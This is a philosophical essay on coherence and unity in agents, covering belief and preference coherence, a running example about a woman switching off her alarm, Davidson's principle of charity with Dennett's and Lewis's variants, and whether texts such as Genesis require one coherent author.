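# Coherence and the Unity of Agents

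## What coherence and unity mean for an agent

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, rather than one that things merely happen to. People are the standard case, but philosophers also apply the word to animals, companies, states and, lately, some computer programs. Much of the writing on agents assumes that an agent is unified, meaning that its beliefs and aims mostly agree and its actions follow from them. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, calls this the mainstream view in moral psychology and notes that its holders treat unity as both a fact about most agents and an ideal, so they regard a divided agent as defective. Real people only loosely match this description. They hold beliefs that clash, break their resolutions, and want things they would rather not want. How divided something can be and still count as one agent depends a good deal on what "agent", "coherent" and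 "unified" mean.

### Agents

Philosophers usually use "agent" to mean something whose behaviour comes from its own aims and its picture of the world. In the widest sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes, an agent is anything that brings about a change in something else, so acid on a coin would qualify. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s set the terms of the modern debate, tied action to intentions and reasons. For example, a woman turns on a light because she wants to see and believes that the switch works. If the light also alerts a burglar, she has alerted the burglar, though she didn't intend to.

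Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have aims. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to credit a thing with beliefs and desires when doing so helps an observer predict what it will do. Realists also require internal states that really represent the world and the goal. Nicholas Shea points out in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that purely behavioural tests of agency already require coherence. On such tests, a thing has an aim only in so far as its behaviour forms a pattern that the aim would explain, so behaviour without a pattern shows no aim. Realist tests don't guarantee coherence in this way, so realists have to ask separately whether a system's internal states work together.

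### Coherence

Alex Worsnip, in *Coherence*, remarks on the "bewildering variety" of ways in which philosophers use the word. According to Way's (2022) review of Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, a person is coherent when her attitudes fit together properly. Shea adds that the purpose of this fit is to keep an agent from acting in ways that undermine itself. Combining these ideas, we can define coherence as consistency among an agent's beliefs, preferences and actions, so that it does not undermine its own aims. Coherence comes in at least three kinds.

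One kind of coherence concerns beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Degrees of confidence can also clash. If someone is 60 per cent sure that it will rain and 41 per cent sure that it will not, the two add up to more than 100 per cent. Complete consistency is probably too much to ask, though. An author can believe every claim in her book and also believe, from some experience of books, that it contains a mistake. Those beliefs cannot all be true, but it is hard to say which of them she should give up.

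Preferences can fail to fit together by forming a circle. Someone who prefers running to swimming, swimming to cycling, and cycling to running has no best option among the three, because whichever she picks, she likes another better.

The remaining kind of coherence concerns actions over time. A man buys a train ticket at nine, sells it at a loss at noon, and buys it again at three. His beliefs and preferences may be consistent at each moment, but he still ends the day with the same ticket and less money. It is less clear that this is always a failing. He may have learned something at noon and something else at three. Some philosophers also deny that coherence across time is ever required, at least for beliefs.

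Coherence has little to do with being right. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist can agree that it is incoherent to believe both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate, while disagreeing about which belief to give up. And a person who believes in astrology is wrong even if their beliefs about it are thoroughly consistent.

An agent can also have many aims and still be coherent. Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat and also wants the respect of friends, who will think less of a glutton. These aims conflict, so the guest weighs them against each other in roughly the same way each time. The guest could score each option for food and for respect, multiply each score by a fixed weight, and add the results. Ranking options by these totals cannot produce a cycle, however many aims are included, because if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher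 than C's, then A's is higher than C's. The guest's choices become incoherent when the weights swing about, as when the guest refuses a plate to keep the friends' respect and ten minutes later gives up that respect for a plate no better.

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) makes a similar point about moods. A person can be a warrior by day and a romantic by night without conflict, because during the day they are content to spend the evening as a romantic. Someone who expects to want to watch a late film normally makes sure the hotel room has a television. Schelling is interested in the person who asks for a room without one precisely because they expect to want the film.

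### Unity

A system has unity when its choices come from one point of view. Unity is easy to confuse with coherence, and Millgram's list of what philosophers have meant by a unified agent includes both. Having a single standpoint for judging what is worth doing is a matter of unity, while following through on decisions and not pursuing conflicting projects are matters of coherence. Rovane's account separates the two. She argues that a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a point of view is what makes a person one person, and that a person can have this commitment while being far from fulfilling it. She also concludes that one human being could contain several persons, and that several human beings could make up one person.

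Unity at a moment differs from unity over time. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard first asks what makes a person who is reading, tapping her foot and feeling thirsty one person at that moment. Her answer is practical. A person has only one body to act with, so if the two halves of her brain sent conflicting orders to her limbs, neither half would get anything done until they agreed. A person who deliberates also thinks of herself as something that exists over and above her desires and chooses among them.

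The body also lasts from one day to the next, but Korsgaard concedes that this is not enough, since the same body could still be a series of agents, each unified only for a time. She argues that they are joined because most of the things people care about take time. Nobody can have a career or a friendship in an instant, and even small health habits presuppose someone who will be there to benefit. This gives a person good reason to act as one agent over time, though it does not guarantee that she will succeed.

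### Ana and the alarm

On Monday evening Ana sets her alarm for six so that she will run before work. When it rings on Tuesday, she switches it off and goes back to sleep. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980) describes a similar case, in which someone resolves in late December to run three miles before breakfast and then fails to get up one January morning. At least four descriptions fit what Ana did.

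She may have changed her mind. On Monday she thought the run was worth getting up early for, but at six she reconsidered, gave more weight to the long day ahead, and decided to sleep. Holton argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that giving up a resolution can be reasonable, for instance when the desire against it turns out to be far stronger than one had imagined, and that sticking to it can then be mere stubbornness.

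Or perhaps at six she still thought she ought to run, but stayed in bed anyway. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement of what is best akrasia. Holton distinguishes it from weakness of will, which he defines as unreasonably giving up a resolution under the very temptation it was meant to defeat. The explanation may also be more ordinary than either. Schelling suggests that we tend to see the person who won't get up as not yet fully alert, and unable at that hour to picture the consequences of staying in bed.

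It is also possible that nothing about Ana changed between evening and morning. At both times she wants to be fit and wants to sleep, but a reward attracts her more when it is close. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, on whose work both Schelling and Holton draw, described this kind of discounting with a hyperbola. In a simple version, the present pull of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay in hours. Suppose the extra sleep is worth 6 and arrives at six o'clock, while the run is worth 10 but she feels its benefit only at nine. At ten the night before, the pull of sleep is 6/9, or about 0.67, and the pull of the run is 10/12, or about 0.83, so she sets the alarm. At six, the pull of sleep is 6 and the pull of the run is 10/4, or 2.5, so her choice reverses even though the size of each reward is the same. If she had discounted by a constant percentage per hour, the ratio between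 the two pulls would have stayed the same all night and her choice would not have reversed. On this description, Ana is one agent with conflicting desires.

Finally, there may be two agents sharing a body. Evening Ana wants to be fit but won't have to get up, while Morning Ana wants to sleep and never agreed to get up. Schelling recalls going to bed as a boy with one blanket too few, to toughen himself for the Antarctic. Each night he made that decision while he was warm, then woke up cold and cursed the boy who had made it.

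Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, describes what it would take for this last description to be literally true. A scientist copies you and your hard-drinking friend Doug into one new body. You have it from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and Doug has it the rest of the time. At first neither of you remembers what the other did. Then the scientist joins up the memories but leaves each of you with your own beliefs, desires and habits. Sebo thinks you and Doug would still owe each other fair terms, much as housemates do. If Ana is like this, then evening Ana and morning Ana have separate aims, and can bargain or use force on each other. Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, defends the more general idea that stretches of a person's life can be agents. Imagine a being who comes into existence exactly like you at thirty, lives through five years exactly like yours, and vanishes. That being would clearly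 be an agent, so it seems that the same five-year stretch of you is one too. Dietz does not regard the argument as conclusive. It would also apply equally to people who get up when the alarm rings, so it gives no special reason to see two agents in Ana.

The behaviour alone cannot decide among the four versions, because in each one the same hand sets the clock and switches it off. A longer record would help somewhat. If this happens every night for a month, it becomes hard to believe that Ana simply changes her mind each morning. If she starts putting the clock across the room, she evidently expects it to be switched off at six otherwise. But a single agent who knows how her desires shift has the same reason to move the clock as an evening agent trying to thwart a morning one. Schelling, who collected tricks of this sort, says only that people act as if they had two selves, and declines to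 say whether they really do.

The choice of description still matters, because it changes where the incoherence lies. If Ana changed her mind for good reason, there may be none. If she acted against her own judgement, she is incoherent at six o'clock but still unified. If her desires conflict, each choice matches what she most wants at the time, and the clash is between what she wants in the evening and what she wants in the morning. If there are two agents, each may be entirely coherent, even though the body they share spends the evening preparing for a run that it never takes. Agency is disunified in this last case, because the parts of the behaviour are purposeful but no single point of view governs the whole.

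### Four claims about coherence

People who say that agents are coherent may have any of these in mind:

- Coherence is necessary for agency. Something without it is not an agent.
- Interpreters must assume coherence. Nobody can work out what another being thinks or wants without supposing that its attitudes mostly hang together, a rule that philosophers call charity.
- Agents ought to be coherent.
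- Capable agents tend to become coherent.

Each of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that Ana was less coherent at six o'clock than she ought to have been. If agency required perfect coherence, there would have been no agent to criticise at that time. Korsgaard and others have argued that a genuine requirement must be possible to violate. So the claim that agents ought to be coherent is hard to reconcile with the claim that agency requires perfect coherence. It is compatible with a milder claim, that an agent needs some coherence and ought to have more.

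Now suppose Ana has a bad knee and running would make it worse. It may still be true that a creature with no steady aims at all would not be an agent. But Ana has reason to spare her knee, and it is not obvious that she has a further reason to make her intentions match her conduct just so that they match. Some philosophers have argued that she does, because coherence is needed for being an agent or for others to be able to interpret one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections: coherence may not be needed for these things, and there may not always be reason to want them. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) proposes instead that coherence may have no importance by itself but matters in combination with other standards, such as responding to evidence.

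The claim about interpreters and the claim about agency could also each be true without the other. A neighbour who hears Ana's alarm through the wall assumes that whoever set it wanted to wake up and believed that alarms wake people. Without some such assumption, the neighbour hears only a noise. But this could be a fact only about how neighbours interpret people, and Ana's mind could be less coherent than any interpretation of it. Alternatively, if realists are right that aims are states one could in principle find inside a head, someone with good enough instruments could list Ana's aims first and only then check whether they cohere well enough to make her an agent. Coherence would then be necessary for agency without anyone having to assume it.

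The claim about capable agents is a prediction, and it could be false even if the other claims were all true. Ana might learn a great deal about training and pacing, become a much faster runner at weekends, and still switch off the alarm. She might also learn over a year to get up whenever she had planned to, but that wouldn't show that she ought to have. Shea argues that the more elaborate a system's machinery for choosing and controlling its actions, the greater the danger that one action will undo what another was for, and so the more the system needs something to keep its aims in balance. He is writing about what would make an AI system an agent, and concludes that engineers will have to design or train such mechanisms in. His argument is that capable agents need coherence, which is a weaker claim than that they come to have it. Human beings are the most capable agents Shea discusses,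 and on his own account substantial incoherence is normal in their conduct.

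## Whether understanding a mind requires finding it rational

Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that nobody can understand a mind without finding it largely rational. In the 1970s he built it around an imaginary task he called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter has to work out what a stranger means and believes without a dictionary or earlier acquaintance. His teacher W. V. Quine had described a similar task, in which a linguist abroad hears a local say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and has to start a translation manual from there. Davidson thought that people face the same task at home, and that a neighbour is easier to understand than a foreigner only because they have more evidence about the neighbour.

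### Davidson's argument

The interpreter starts by observing the speaker's behaviour and what is going on around him. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) rules out detailed information about his beliefs and intentions, because she would not have it before she understood his language. Davidson does let her go a little beyond raw behaviour, since he assumes she can tell when the speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means.

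A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the world. Davidson called this a "vector of two forces", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other. But she knows neither, so she is like someone who has to find two numbers and knows only that they add up to ten.

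She gets around this by making two assumptions about the speaker's beliefs, together called the principle of charity. She assumes that his beliefs mostly agree with one another and that he reasons more or less logically. She also assumes that, about plain matters in front of them both, he believes what she would believe in his place. With his beliefs provisionally fixed, she can assign meanings to his words, test them against what he says next, and then correct the beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she may have to give up any particular belief she has attributed to the speaker, but Davidson did not think she could ever give up charity itself.

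So far the argument concerns interpreters, but Davidson also concluded that a creature would have no beliefs at all if no interpreter could find enough consistency in it. That conclusion needs a further premise, interpretationism, which says that there is nothing more to having a belief than what an interpreter could find. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, define interpretationism as the view that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that make sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. They quote Davidson's claim that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a speaker believes. Without interpretationism, an interpreter who failed completely could conclude only that she was unable to identify the creature's beliefs.

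### Interpreting a man at a window

*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the German sentence "Es regnet" as an example. We can extend the example by supposing that the interpreter knows no German and lives opposite a man who speaks only German. Every morning for a month, she points at the street and says the sentence to him. It rains on twenty mornings and is dry on ten. He agrees on nineteen of the wet mornings and none of the dry ones.

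She might guess that the sentence means "It is raining" and that he was right on 29 mornings out of 30, or that it means "It is dry" and that he was wrong on those same 29. Both guesses fit the record exactly. She rules out the second by assuming that he can see rain when it is in front of him.

Watching what he wears would not let her settle the matter without charity. He puts on a raincoat on the mornings when he agrees, but someone determined to keep the second guess can say that he thinks it is dry and enjoys being too warm. So she has to be charitable about his desires as well.

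Interpreting logical words depends on the other part of charity. She notices that he accepts "Es regnet nicht" on exactly the mornings when he rejects "Es regnet", and that other pairs of sentences follow the same pattern, so she takes "nicht" to mean "not". This is a good inference only if he generally avoids accepting both a sentence and its denial. If he accepted both sentences most mornings, she would do better to doubt her translation of "nicht" than to conclude that he believed a contradiction.

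She still has to explain the wet morning when he said no. When she learns that his curtains were still closed, she counts it as a mistake. This is consistent with the principle of charity because the mistake makes sense given everything else she thinks about him.

Charity sometimes supports two interpretations equally well. If a speaker calls emeralds "blue", an interpreter can say that he means green by the word and is right, or that he means blue and is wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides between these, and compared the choice to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The speaker is consistent either way. The case that matters for Davidson's argument is one in which a speaker's yeses and noes bear no relation to anything, and no revision of the translation helps. Davidson's view is that such a speaker is only making sounds, not expressing strange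 beliefs.

### Dennett and Lewis

Daniel Dennett's interpreter wants to predict what something will do, whether or not it can talk. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to do this. The interpreter can work from the thing's physics, or from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour it is set for. The third way is to take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs.

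Dennett applies the method to clams and chess computers but not to the lectern he is speaking from. Saying that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts only that it will stay put, which everybody already knew. He also denies that beliefs exist only in the eye of the observer. He argues that Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless different finger movements and sounds would all count as ordering the same 500 shares.

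In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what goes on inside his head, his whole history, and what he would do in other circumstances. Nobody could know all this, but Lewis is asking how the physical facts about Karl settle what Karl believes, desires and means, not proposing a method for finding out.

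He answers that the right interpretation is the one that best satisfies six principles, which he takes from common sense. One is charity. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does, so that his act ideally has the highest expected utility. Suppose Karl is 60 per cent sure of rain and getting soaked has a utility of −10 for him. Leaving his raincoat at home then has an expected utility of 0.6 × −10, or −6. Carrying it has a utility of −2, so he takes it. But he would also take it if he were 30 per cent sure of rain and getting soaked had a utility of −20. We therefore have to work out his beliefs and desires together from what he does, just as we have to work out his beliefs and meanings together from what he says. The remaining four principles concern language. Karl should generally try to speak truly, his beliefs should show in what he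 is disposed to say, the rules of his language should be finite and fairly simple, and his beliefs should be the same whether expressed in his language or in ours.

The three philosophers also differ in how much rationality they assume. Davidson's interpreter assumes the speaker is mostly consistent and correct. Dennett's starts by assuming the agent is perfectly rational, believing everything its beliefs imply and never contradicting itself, and then assumes less as the evidence requires. Lewis asks only that Karl conform to the principles "more or less". He thought Davidson relied too heavily on speech, and preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of his behaviour before turning to what his words mean.

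Chalmers (2025) says in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that projects that work from behaviour alone have gradually lost favour to projects like Lewis's. This counts against Davidson's first premise, but it weakens his conclusion less than one might expect, because Lewis's interpreter knows everything about Karl's brain and still needs charity to infer his beliefs from it.

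### Errors that make sense

In its simplest form, the principle of charity requires an interpreter to treat a speaker as right as often as possible. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity. It requires the interpreter to assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires are related to one another and to the world roughly as her own are, and to attribute to him the beliefs and desires she would have in his circumstances.

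The two rules can produce different translations. Suppose that on a dry day a lawn sprinkler sprays the German speaker's window and he says "Es regnet". An interpreter who wanted only to maximise the speaker's true beliefs might translate the sentence as "Water is hitting the window". Grandy's interpreter keeps the translation "It is raining" and concludes that the speaker was wrong, as anyone sitting there would have been.

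Interpretationists can accept this, and largely have already. Davidson sometimes spoke of maximising agreement, but on the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, his considered aim was to make the speaker intelligible, even if that meant attributing some false beliefs. Lewis says that we should attribute to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. Accepting Grandy's rule does weaken the claim that speakers must be mostly right, because someone brought up on bad evidence could be intelligibly wrong about a great deal. It weakens the claim about coherence much less, since the man's mistake makes sense only if it follows from other things he believes, for instance that water on the window usually comes from the sky.

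In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object to any rule that has interpreters project their own minds onto others. They describe a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction. The child rightly supposes that his father has beliefs he himself cannot express. If the father could have only beliefs that the child could project, he would not have these. The natural reply is that interpretationists tie belief to an ideal interpreter, not to whoever happens to be listening. That seems right, but this interpreter then needs every concept the speaker has, and so is no longer much like a person imagining herself in someone else's place.

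### Some of the right inferences

No one can draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe. Checking a set of beliefs for consistency by brute force means going through every combination of true and false. For 100 independent claims there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. At a trillion a second, that would take about 40 billion years. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that to have beliefs, an agent needs to make only some of the sound inferences that would serve its purposes.

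Fodor and Lepore make a related point against Dennett, that predicting a creature's behavior does not require assuming it is rational. Dennett had argued that without this assumption we could not rule out the creature's doing something utterly stupid, and so could not predict it at all. They answer that belief would still be useful for prediction if people drew an obvious conclusion only 87 per cent of the time. Some predictions even rely on irrationality. If a chess player reliably falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, an opponent can set one and expect it to work without knowing what is wrong with the player's planning. In their view, people are predictable because there are psychological laws, and these could just as well connect two mental states when neither gives a reason for the other.

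Dennett can give up perfect rationality without much trouble. In *True Believers* he says that the interpreter needs a system to be only rational enough to reach the conclusions relevant to what it is doing at the moment. The knight fork is harder to answer. A defender of charity will say that the opponent can describe the blunder only because she takes the player to know how knights move, to want to win, and to think the move a good one. Fodor and Lepore anticipate this appeal to a background of rationality and complain that nobody has argued for it. The chess case does seem to have such a background, but one example cannot show that every case must. The requirement that remains is close to Cherniak's, that an agent must make enough of the right inferences to have beliefs, and he sets no exact point at which it makes too few.

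### Beliefs without an overall pattern

The most serious challenge is to interpretationism itself. Realists, who take a belief to be a representation inside the head, often hold that what it represents depends on its own connections to the world. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2011 estimate that most philosophers of mind probably hold some view of this kind. For example, certain neurons in the visual system fire when there is an edge at a particular angle. On a simple version of the view, they represent edges because they fire this way, and they would still represent edges however incoherent the rest of the mind was.

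Fodor and Lepore add that interpretationists cannot settle the matter by defining "belief" to cover only states that are mostly true and consistent. Under that definition, a muddled creature has no beliefs, but it might have "shmeliefs", which have the same contents and play the same role but need not be mostly true or consistent. To rule out shmeliefs, an interpretationist has to show that a state can have content only if it belongs to a largely rational pattern.

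Dennett discusses a simple thermostat with a state that we might call the belief that the room is too cold. Connected to different equipment, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so the state has very little to do with rooms or cold in particular. The device could also be given a way to see people shivering, some information about geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. As its states come to support one another and guide more kinds of action, it becomes harder to find another setting in which the whole arrangement would work, and more reasonable to say that the device has beliefs about heat.

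A realist can answer that the link to the boiler gave the state some content from the start, and Dennett more or less concedes this. His argument probably applies to some kinds of belief more than others. Chalmers reports a widespread opinion that theories based on what a state carries information about work well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. For abstract concepts, philosophers usually appeal to how the thinker uses the concept in reasoning and action. If someone drew conclusions at random, it would be hard to say what made them conclusions about democracy. So a creature with almost no coherence might see edges and colours, but it probably could not have political opinions.

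Realists and interpretationists also disagree about muddled people. Suppose Ana calls herself a runner, buys new shoes every spring, and never runs. A strong realist says she either believes she is a runner or doesn't, even if nobody can tell which. Dennett says that in cases of self-deception there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes, although it is a fact that the interpretive method fails there.

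### How much coherence, and in what

Given these objections, Davidson's argument supports a modest requirement. Someone with beliefs, or at least with beliefs about anything abstract, must draw some of the conclusions that matter to them, and act on those conclusions, often enough to form a pattern against which particular mistakes and contradictions stand out. This allows a great deal of disorder, including Ana's trouble with her alarm.

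Lewis later loosened the requirement further in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he argues that the correct interpretation of Karl is the one that works best for Karl's kind, even if it fits Karl himself badly. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17, because of what the state does in normal ones. Lewis thinks the state means the same in the faulty calculator, even though it no longer does that job there. In the same way, a badly disordered person might have beliefs that nobody could work out from that person alone. Lewis adds that such people have to be exceptions, since the pattern has to hold for most of the kind.

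The argument also does not show that the coherent thing must be a whole person. In Davidson's more careful statements, the unit is one individual's speech over a given period, and he later explained some irrationality by dividing the mind. Dennett is less restrictive still in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), a summary of his own book. He counts any system that the method predicts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards", which could in principle include a group of people or part of one person.

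Suppose the man at the window says "Es regnet" in the mornings when it rains, but in the afternoons only when it is dry. If the interpreter uses one translation all day, he is right about half the time. She could say instead that the sentence changes its meaning at noon, or that two speakers share the body. Either interpretation makes him right nearly all the time, so she cannot use charity to choose between them. She would need other evidence, such as whether he keeps afternoon appointments that he made in the morning.

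She also can't keep dividing him whenever he contradicts himself. With enough divisions, every part would be consistent because it would be a single remark, but no one can interpret a speaker from one remark. Each part has to include enough behavior, over a long enough time, to show a pattern, and many different ways of dividing a person could meet that condition.

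## Whether a text needs one coherent author

Readers often treat a text much as Davidson's interpreter treats a speaker, and suppose that one person with mostly consistent beliefs wrote it. They do this even though they usually have only the text, whereas the interpreter can point at things nearby and try another sentence on the speaker. The author may be dead or unknown, and there may have been several authors.

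The argument that a text needs one coherent author has three steps. First, marks are a text only if somebody produced them with an intention. Second, reading a text as one work means supposing that one intention lies behind all of it. Third, one intention implies an author whose statements fit together. The first two steps belong to intentionalism, the view that a text means what its author intended. Critics and historians more often assume the third step than argue for it.

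### Marks and intentions

The literary critics Knapp and Michaels defended the first step in two essays, beginning with "Against Theory" in 1982. They ask us to imagine a wave leaving a Wordsworth poem written in the sand of a beach. Either something capable of intentions, such as a spirit of the sea, wrote it, or the marks are a hugely improbable accident. Knapp and Michaels think that if the marks are an accident, they only look like words and mean nothing. According to *What if?*, a reply to Michaels, he has returned to this example in many of his later writings.

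Hobbs (1988), in *Against Confusion*, has the opposite intuition. He thinks the marks are words, since otherwise nobody would find them remarkable. But he doubts that anyone's intuitions about such a far-fetched case are worth much, so he turns to ordinary cases. The New York Times once reported that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft was carrying a message "in the form of a plague", when the writer had meant "plaque". Readers enjoy the misprint because the printed sentence means something the writer did not intend.

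In another of his examples, someone types 1129.35 − 959.47 into a pocket calculator, which displays 169.88. The designer almost certainly never considered this sum, and it would be odd to credit the calculator with intentions. Yet the user can copy the answer onto a tax return and, by signing the return, become legally responsible for what the answer means.

An intentionalist can reply that both cases have intentions in the background, since somebody set out to print an article and somebody built the calculator to display the answers to sums. That is a fair reply if a text needs only some suitable connection to an intention. But it makes the first step much less useful to the rest of the argument, because the later steps require an author who meant these particular words, and nobody meant "plague" or 169.88.

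Other critics accept that authors have intentions but doubt that readers should care about them. Compagno (2012), in *Theories of Authorship and Intention in the Twentieth Century*, describes William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley's argument that a poet's intention is not a standard for judging a poem. If the poet succeeded, the poem already shows what he was trying to do, and if he failed, the critic has to look for the intention outside the poem. Roland Barthes later complained that giving a text an author limits what readers may find in it. *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition* objects to an assumption that often lies behind such doubts, that the intention is in the author's head and separate from the work. This seems a good objection to at least Wimsatt and Beardsley's claim about failed poems, since people can usually recognise a failed joke as a joke without other evidence of what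 the comedian intended.

### One work and one intention

An obvious objection to letting authors decide what their words mean is that the words belong to everyone. "My daughter goes to a pretty little girls' school" is ambiguous in several ways, and the first person to say it did not settle its meaning for all later speakers. Samuel Wheeler accepts this in *Intentionalism and Texts with Too Many Authors*, but replies that a text is not just a string of words.

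Wheeler's answer depends on a distinction between copies and duplicates. Two inscriptions are duplicates if they have the same characters in the same order. One is a copy of the other only if it also exists because of the other, normally because somebody set out to reproduce it. The comedian Henny Youngman had the line "Take my wife, please." A man on a hijacked plane, told that either he or his wife is about to go out of the door, might say the same words without having heard of Youngman. He would not be joking, and his words would be a duplicate of Youngman's line but not a copy. A paperback of the *Critique of Pure Reason* does go back through a chain of copies to what Kant wrote. Wheeler concludes that Kant's intention bears on the paperback in much the way that a speaker's intention bears on an utterance.

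This gives a text an author, but it doesn't yet make the text one work. Suppose someone finds a sheet of paper with a shopping list at the top and a love letter underneath. She will wonder what the groceries have to do with the love letter only if she takes the whole sheet for a single text, such as a poem. According to Wheeler, to view a text as a meaningful whole is to posit a single intention responsible for all of it. He adds that the text really is one work only if somebody actually had that intention, so a reader who takes the sheet for a poem could be wrong.

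Japanese linked verse is a harder case. Hobbs describes how three or four poets take turns to write a poem of 36 stanzas, relating each stanza to the one before it but not necessarily to any earlier one. A new stanza often changes what the previous one seems to be about, including its setting, the sex of the person in it, and even the meanings of its words. So a typical stanza has one meaning its author intended and another the next poet gave it, and the poem depends on both. The result is clearly one poem, and the poets share an intention to make a linked poem, but none of them intends what the whole poem means. Wheeler's claim covers this case only if a plan to make something together is enough to count as the single intention.

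### From one intention to consistent statements

Even when a text has only one writer, her single intention may not make its statements consistent. An author who expects her book to contain a mistake still intends to write one work. If she is right about the mistake, two of her claims may well contradict each other. She presumably intended her claims to be consistent, but people often fail to do what they intend.

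Readers' habits may explain why the step seems natural. Foucault, in *What Is an Author?*, points out that readers use an author's name to group texts together and to explain some of them by others, as well as to pick out a person. Saying that Homer did not exist may mean that several people have been mixed together under one name. A group of mathematicians published under the name "Bourbaki", and Kierkegaard wrote under several names, including Victor Eremita, Climacus and Constantine Constantius. Readers also have to decide what belongs to an author's work. For example, an editor who wanted to publish everything Nietzsche wrote would have to decide whether to include a laundry list found in a notebook of his aphorisms.

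In the same essay he recalls how Saint Jerome, in the fourth century, decided whether several books under one name were by the same person. The name was not enough, because two people could share a name or one could borrow another's. Jerome removed a book from an author's list if it was worse than the others, if its ideas conflicted with theirs, if its style was different, or if it mentioned events after the author's death. The rule about conflicting ideas makes an author look consistent whatever he really thought, because it removes any book in which he disagreed with himself.

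Modern critics seldom need to authenticate texts, but on Foucault's account they still construct authors in much the same way. They attribute unevenness in the writing to the author's growth or to outside influence, and they assume that contradictions resolve at some level of the author's thought, perhaps an unconscious one.

Alexander Nehamas accepts that readers construct authors and recommends that they do it openly. *Truth-Claiming in Fiction* (Mikkonen 2009) explains Nehamas's idea of a postulated author, an imagined agent whose actions would account for the features of the text. Readers adopt this author provisionally and revise it as they read. The postulated author is someone the historical writer could have been, rather than the actual writer, and means what the writer could have meant. One attraction of the idea is that it applies as well to Homer as to Kant, since it doesn't require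 the text to have been written by one person.

The philosopher Robert Stecker objects that much of this talk can be restated as hypotheses about the real author. We can test this by imagining that newly found letters prove a novelist never had a certain theme in mind. If critics then drop their reading, they were guessing about the novelist. If they keep it because she could have meant it, they have made their author consistent themselves. Mikkonen adds that only real people can assert anything. Postulating an author therefore doesn't help someone who wants to know whether Tolstoy believed the theory of history in *War and Peace*.

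Mikkonen's epigraph is a joke from a Jorge Luis Borges story, in which critics take two very different works, such as the *Tao Te Ching* and the *1001 Nights*, credit them to one writer, and conscientiously work out that writer's psychology. A clever enough critic could probably do this. But if a reader can postulate a single author for any two books, succeeding in doing so is no evidence that there was one.

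Readers may also expect consistency for reasons that have little to do with authors. Hobbs suggests that the demand for coherence in texts comes from general habits of mental economy, the same habits that lead people to look for causes and to assume that two apparently separate things are one. If he is right, a reader can look for connections between two paragraphs without first forming a view about who wrote them.

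### The animals in the ark

The Book of Genesis is a good test case because it has long had readers who thought it had one author and, more recently, readers who thought it had several. In Genesis 6, God tells Noah to take two of each kind of animal into the ark. In Genesis 7, God tells him to take seven pairs of each clean kind and one pair of each unclean kind. For sheep, which are clean, the first instruction requires two animals and the second requires fourteen.

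For readers who believed that the first five books of the Bible were the word of God, this could not be a contradiction. Wheeler reports the traditional solution, which the commentator Rashi passed on in the eleventh century. The first instruction means "at least two", and the second is more specific. Fourteen is at least two, so Noah can obey both. Taken by itself, this reading is sensible. A host who asks every guest to bring a bottle, and later asks one of them to bring six, has not contradicted himself.

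Modern scholars think that editors joined two flood stories by different writers. This explains why the Hebrew calls God "Elohim" in the first passage and "Yahweh" in the second, which Rashi's solution does not explain. The names also differ in the opening chapters. In Genesis 1, Elohim creates the world by giving orders. In Genesis 3, Yahweh walks in the garden, asks where Adam is, and says that the man has become "like one of us" and must not also eat from the tree of life.

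A determined reader can also take the walking as a figure of speech and the question as rhetorical, since God knows where Adam is. Similarly, Midianites sell Joseph to Potiphar in Egypt in Genesis 37, but Ishmaelites do so in Genesis 39. Rashi's answer is that there were two caravans and that Joseph changed hands more than once. Each of these explanations is possible, but each resolves only one difficulty. If there were several writers, we would expect difficulties of all these kinds. We would also expect changes of vocabulary, which researchers have since tried to detect by computer.

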